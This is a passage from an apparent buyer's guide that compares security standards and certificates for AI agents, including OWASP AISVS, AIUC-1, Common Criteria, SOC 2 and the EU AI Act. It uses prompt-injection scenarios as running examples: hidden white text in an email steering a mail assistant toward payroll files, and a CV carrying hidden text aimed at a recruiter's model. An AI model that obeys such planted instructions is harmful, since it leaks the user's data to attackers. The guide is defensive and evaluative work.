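Cline could truthfully say that it removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes of public disclosure, but it had already had Khan's report for 39 days, and the stolen token worked for another eight days. GCVE counts unpatched time only until the first recorded patch, so a failed first patch, like Microsoft's in April, could make its figure too low. A useful figure for buyers would count the time from the first report to the vendor until the whole attack, including any stolen token, stops working.

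## Standards, audits and certificates

Few buyers have time to collect design documents, test results and incident figures from every vendor. A certificate could save Dana's company much of that work, because an outsider has already examined the product and vouched for it. How much work it saves depends on what the outsider did. In some schemes the examiners read policies and records, and in a few they attack the agent.

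### OWASP's three levels

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is the nearest thing to a public tier system for AI security. Version 1.0, released in 2026, has 12 chapters containing 191 requirements that OWASP describes as testable, and it assigns each requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 contains baseline controls for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that face customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP says most production systems should aim for at least this level. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other targets that need defence against sophisticated attacks. Dana's assistant can open payroll files, so her company should expect Level 2 or above.

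These levels have an advantage over a tier that a vendor makes up, because anyone can look up the requirements and the vendor can't rewrite them to suit its product.

One requirement for agents, C9.4.3, reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An assessor can verify this from the system's settings. Rotation is useful because a stolen credential stops working at the next change. If Cline had replaced its publishing tokens every day, the one its staff failed to delete might have expired before anyone misused it. But C9.4.3 sets no maximum interval, so a company that changed its credentials every five years would also satisfy the wording.

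*OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard's guide for the assurance company LRQA, summarises many of the other requirements. The requirements for agents include human approval for high-impact actions, isolation of tools, authorisation checks while the agent runs, and a kill switch. For MCP, the protocol that connects tools to agents, they include a list of permitted servers and a check of the access token on every request. The system must also screen tool responses for indirect prompt injection before they reach the model.

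Most of these controls limit what a misled agent can do, which is sensible because guardrails often fail against adaptive attacks. The screening requirement is mainly about how much content gets screened. A vendor that ran the Sentinel classifier on every tool response would be screening all of them, even though Sentinel caught only 2% of the attacks hidden in tables in Mozilla.ai's test. To judge how well the screening works, an assessor would need a test result and a number to compare it with. AISVS has a chapter on adversarial robustness, and its research wiki suggests audit steps and evidence for each requirement, but OWASP's overview of the standard gives no maximum attack success rate for any level.

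The overview names no certifying body either. OWASP modelled AISVS on its older standard for web applications, which states that OWASP doesn't certify vendors or software. A vendor that advertises "AISVS Level 3" may therefore have assessed itself or paid a security firm to do it. Dana's company should ask which it did and request the result for each requirement, since a vendor might have marked difficult ones as not applicable.

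It should also ask for the version. OWASP recommends writing requirement identifiers in full, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3", because later versions may change the numbering, and it treats a reference without a version as meaning the latest text. Work on version 1.01 has begun, so a vendor that leaves "AISVS Level 2" on its website without a version could soon be claiming to meet requirements that nobody has checked it against.

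In September 2026, OWASP announced a separate Agent Control Standard. In the announcement, Rick Caccia of the security company WitnessAI calls it an important step towards clear guidance on identity, governance, testing and runtime controls. WitnessAI had just become a sponsor of the OWASP project, so his praise isn't independent. Following the standard may well help a vendor build safer agents, but a buyer would still need test results to know how much safer they are.

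### What a higher level meant for Windows 2000

Security levels have confused buyers before. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating computer products, has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, evaluators test the product's functions against its specification. At EAL4 they also review its design and some of its source code, and at EAL7 the developer has to supply a formal, mathematical account of the design. A product reaches a higher level by undergoing a more thorough evaluation of its vendor's claims. The vendor makes these claims in a document called the *security target*, which sets out what the product protects and against which threats.

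Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002. Its security target followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile, a US government template for systems with a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that faced only casual or inadvertent attempts to break in. The template expressly excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. In August 2003, less than a year after the certificate, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The evaluators may have done everything EAL4 required, but they had evaluated Windows for an environment much less hostile than the internet.

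In later versions of the Common Criteria, evaluators assume a more capable attacker at higher levels, from one with basic skill and resources at EAL2 to a highly capable one at EAL6 and EAL7. But the security target still defines what they test. If Dana's vendor wrote one that left out incoming email, evaluators could complete an evaluation at the top level without sending any poisoned messages.

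Each successive AISVS level adds controls, but none specifies how thoroughly an assessor must test them. One assessor might approve a Level 3 system after reading its documents, while another might spend weeks attacking a Level 1 system. A buyer comparing two AISVS claims therefore has to ask how each assessor tested the system, as well as which level it met.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

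The AIUC-1 certification includes tests of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six domains. Vendors undergo an audit once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited.

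Nine of the controls concern security, according to LatticeFlow, which publishes the framework's wording. One requires a programme of adversarial testing by "qualified third parties". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also lists access controls, monitoring, and safeguards against prompt injection and jailbreaks in the security domain. A control outside that domain could help Dana more than any of these. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarises it as limiting an agent to data relevant to the task, taking the user's role into account. An assistant that followed this strictly couldn't open payroll while summarising the morning's mail.

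AIUC seems to require testing but not a particular result. Zeltser's account mentions no maximum attack success rate, and the testing control is about having a programme and who runs it. If testers reached three of 60 goals, as in the rewritten claim for Dana's assistant, AIUC might ask the vendor to fix the three weaknesses and then issue the certificate. That would be reasonable, since few useful agents could meet a rule that no attack may ever succeed. But another vendor might hold the same certificate after testers reached 12 goals. Dana's company should ask AIUC how many successful attacks it tolerates, and ask the vendor how many the testers achieved.

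The quarterly tests are one of the scheme's best features, because an annual audit alone would miss most changes to an agent. But a model could still be released and replaced between two tests, since DeepSeek's releases under one name came about every two months. Zeltser also warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer who wants the newer results has to ask for them.

### The vendor's choices and AIUC's five roles

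The framework contains no definition of an AI agent, as Zeltser points out, and this leaves each vendor free to draw the boundary itself and to pick the product it puts forward. The vendor also chooses the tools, data flows and setting that the audit covers. Dana's vendor could submit its assistant with mail reading turned on and sending turned off, then sell it with both turned on. The certificate would be genuine, but the auditors would not have examined the combination that lets a thief take the payroll file.

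The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms want repeat business. Zeltser says promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, an older kind of audit report. AIUC-1 partly protects against this. The auditor collects the evidence and writes the report, but AIUC runs the technical tests, so a vendor can't avoid a hard test just by hiring a lenient auditor.

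That protection depends on AIUC, which writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zack Korman, a critic whom Zeltser cites, argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in an independent catalogue of quality standards, cautions that a single small company is behind the scheme.

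AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a better answer than the rating agencies had, since they didn't have to compensate investors whenever a highly rated bond failed. But an insurer can profit even if some of its customers suffer losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC insures 100 agents for $40,000 a year each, and two of them let attackers steal files, causing losses of $1 million each. AIUC would collect $4 million and pay out $2 million, leaving it with $2 million before expenses.

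Insurance also gives AIUC no reason to guard against undetected thefts, because they cost it nothing. Insurers often pass part of their risk to other companies, and the more AIUC passed on, the less it would lose by certifying a weak agent. The founders' argument would be much stronger if AIUC published how much of each loss it bears and whether its policies cover theft by prompt injection.

Zeltser still advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls. That seems fair, because a certificate from a company with a conflict of interest can be worth more than one from a body that has no conflict but never examined the agent.

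### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and HITRUST

A vendor's security page may display other certificates that have less to do with agents. SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, such as who can log in to its servers. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. If the vendor's listed controls included a rule that two people must approve any guardrail change, a Type 2 report would be good evidence that staff followed it, but wouldn't show whether the guardrail caught anything.

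ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's management system for AI, meaning how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its decisions. In principle, a company could measure a 5% attack success rate, formally accept the risk and still be certified. HITRUST, a US organisation that began in health care, offers an AI security certification in addition to its general ones. An outside assessor checks the company's controls, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before issuing a certificate.

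| Scheme | What the examiners look at | Who runs or oversees it | Do they attack the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A company's general controls | AICPA, the US accountants' institute | Not required, though a company may offer a penetration test as evidence |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system around the AI | Accredited certification bodies | No |
| HITRUST's AI certification | Security controls around an AI system | HITRUST | Mainly a review of controls, which may include records of the company's own attack tests |
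| AIUC-1 | Controls on the agent the vendor submits | AIUC | Yes, in AIUC's technical tests |
| AISVS 1.0 | Up to 191 requirements, depending on the level | OWASP wrote it and names no certifier | Depends on the assessor |

The management certificates can support a claim about upkeep. Cline responded slowly to Khan's report and deleted the wrong token, and both were failures of procedure. An auditor who reviewed how the company had handled its last few vulnerability reports might have quickly found the first failure. Zeltser suggests checking whether the holder of an AIUC-1 certificate also has ISO/IEC 42001, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around it.

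A company that passes its audits can still sell a weak defence. SecureIQLab (2026), a testing laboratory in Texas, ran over 4,500 attacks against 12 cloud network firewalls. They averaged 94.3% for compliance, a score for enforcing regulations and policies, but only 48.7% against advanced techniques for evading detection. This is only an analogy for prompt-injection defence, because the products were network firewalls and the laboratory scored their compliance features, not certificates their makers held. The averages also don't show whether the most compliant products were the best or the worst at stopping evasion.

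### What laboratories have measured

Independent laboratories have also begun to test injection defences. SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* reports on 12 products that filter traffic to web applications, all tested against the same attacks. Nine scored 100% against prompt injection, while the weakest scored 35%. The group did worse on compliance, averaging only 63.95%.

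The 35% score is useful to that product's customers, but it's less clear what the results tell customers of the other nine. Every product faced the same attacks, so this was a static test, and adaptive attackers still got past PIGuard after it had scored perfectly on a static test. SecureIQLab's summary gives a total of 1,608 attack payloads but no separate count for injection, so a buyer can't calculate how much a score of 100% rules out.

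SecureIQLab tested for false alarms on AI traffic with only 35 harmless requests meant for language models. If a product passed all 35, and they were a random sample of normal traffic, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 8.2%. At that rate, the filter would wrongly block about 820 of the 10,000 emails Dana's company handles each day. SecureIQLab also tested 1,452 harmless web requests, a much better sample. Four products flagged none of them, and the worst flagged 275, or 18.9%.

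SecureIQLab also sorts the products into four tiers, including "Leader". It bases the tiers on general security and operations scores that leave out the results for language models, so the product that scored 35% against prompt injection could in principle be a Leader. SecureIQLab discloses this and says a tier isn't an endorsement, but a buyer who saw the badge on a page about AI security might easily assume that it covered injection.

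Unlike most of the guardrails in Dana's pipeline, these products inspect web requests coming into an application. The supplier's message reaches her assistant through its mail-reading tool, so the firewall might never receive the white paragraph, depending on how the company has connected its systems.

A second test by the same laboratory would be more relevant. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) describes 32 scenarios for products that guard language models. The first eight cover input, including direct and indirect injection and attacks hidden in media such as images. Thirteen cover output and three cover retrieved documents. The last eight check for false alarms, with material such as harmless text that quotes an attack. This is a good case to include because a company's security team will receive many emails that discuss prompt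 injection.

SecureIQLab will also deduct points from products that block an attack without recording it. A company that doesn't know about a blocked email can't warn anyone or look for others like it. The laboratory planned to begin testing in April 2026 and publish the results at the Black Hat security conference that summer, but a web search did not find them.

Buyers are unlikely to find a ranking elsewhere yet. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a small directory still in beta, listed 17 products in November 2026. It checks each description against the vendor's site or another public source. Its lab results for products including Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Microsoft's Prompt Shields were still marked "pending".

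### European standards and Article 15

Europe has a baseline standard for AI security, ETSI EN 304 223. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes the standard's 13 principles, which cover a system's life from design to retirement. The risks it addresses include indirect prompt injection. Because a baseline is what every product should reach, meeting it can't justify calling a defence top-tier.

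Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require *high-risk* systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be resilient against outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. It doesn't name prompt injection, but a stranger who makes an agent obey hidden white text in an email is clearly altering its use.

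The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its purpose. Dana's mail assistant probably falls outside the category, but software that filters job applications falls within it. Article 15 should therefore eventually cover the attack in David C's example, a CV with hidden text aimed at the recruiter's model.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

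Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate, so compliance depends largely on how people interpret "appropriate". For most of the listed uses, the provider may assess its own compliance. If it follows an official European standard written for the Act, regulators will presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free guide to AI security, says that it shaped the draft security standard. Two providers' results might become comparable if the final version specified an attacker and a number of attempts, but if it required only a risk assessment and suitable measures, each provider would in effect choose its own test.

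Article 13 could help buyers in either case. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested it. A recruitment company could ask for that passage before signing a contract.

### Five lines to look for in a certificate

If Dana's vendor sends her company a certificate and the report behind it, the company can follow Zeltser's advice to buyers by identifying the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered, and asking for the latest retest. The table's wording is invented, but a reader could use it to judge a certificate from any of these schemes.

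| Line | Too vague to use | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | "The vendor's AI platform" | The mail assistant, including the sub-agent that reads invoices |
| Version | "Current release" | Version 4.2, with the names of its models and the guardrail settings of 1 September |
| Tools | "Standard integrations" | Mail reading, file search and sending, all turned on; no tools added by customers |
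| Data flows | "Customer data" | Mail from strangers and shared files going in; summaries and approved outgoing mail coming out |
| Last test | "Certified 2026" | Attack tests ended on 18 September; a retest is due by 18 December |

Dana's company should compare each line with the assistant it now runs. If the company has connected its payment system since the test, for example, the assistant has a tool that the testers never tried to misuse. The company could turn that tool off until the next test, or ask the vendor to bring the test forward.
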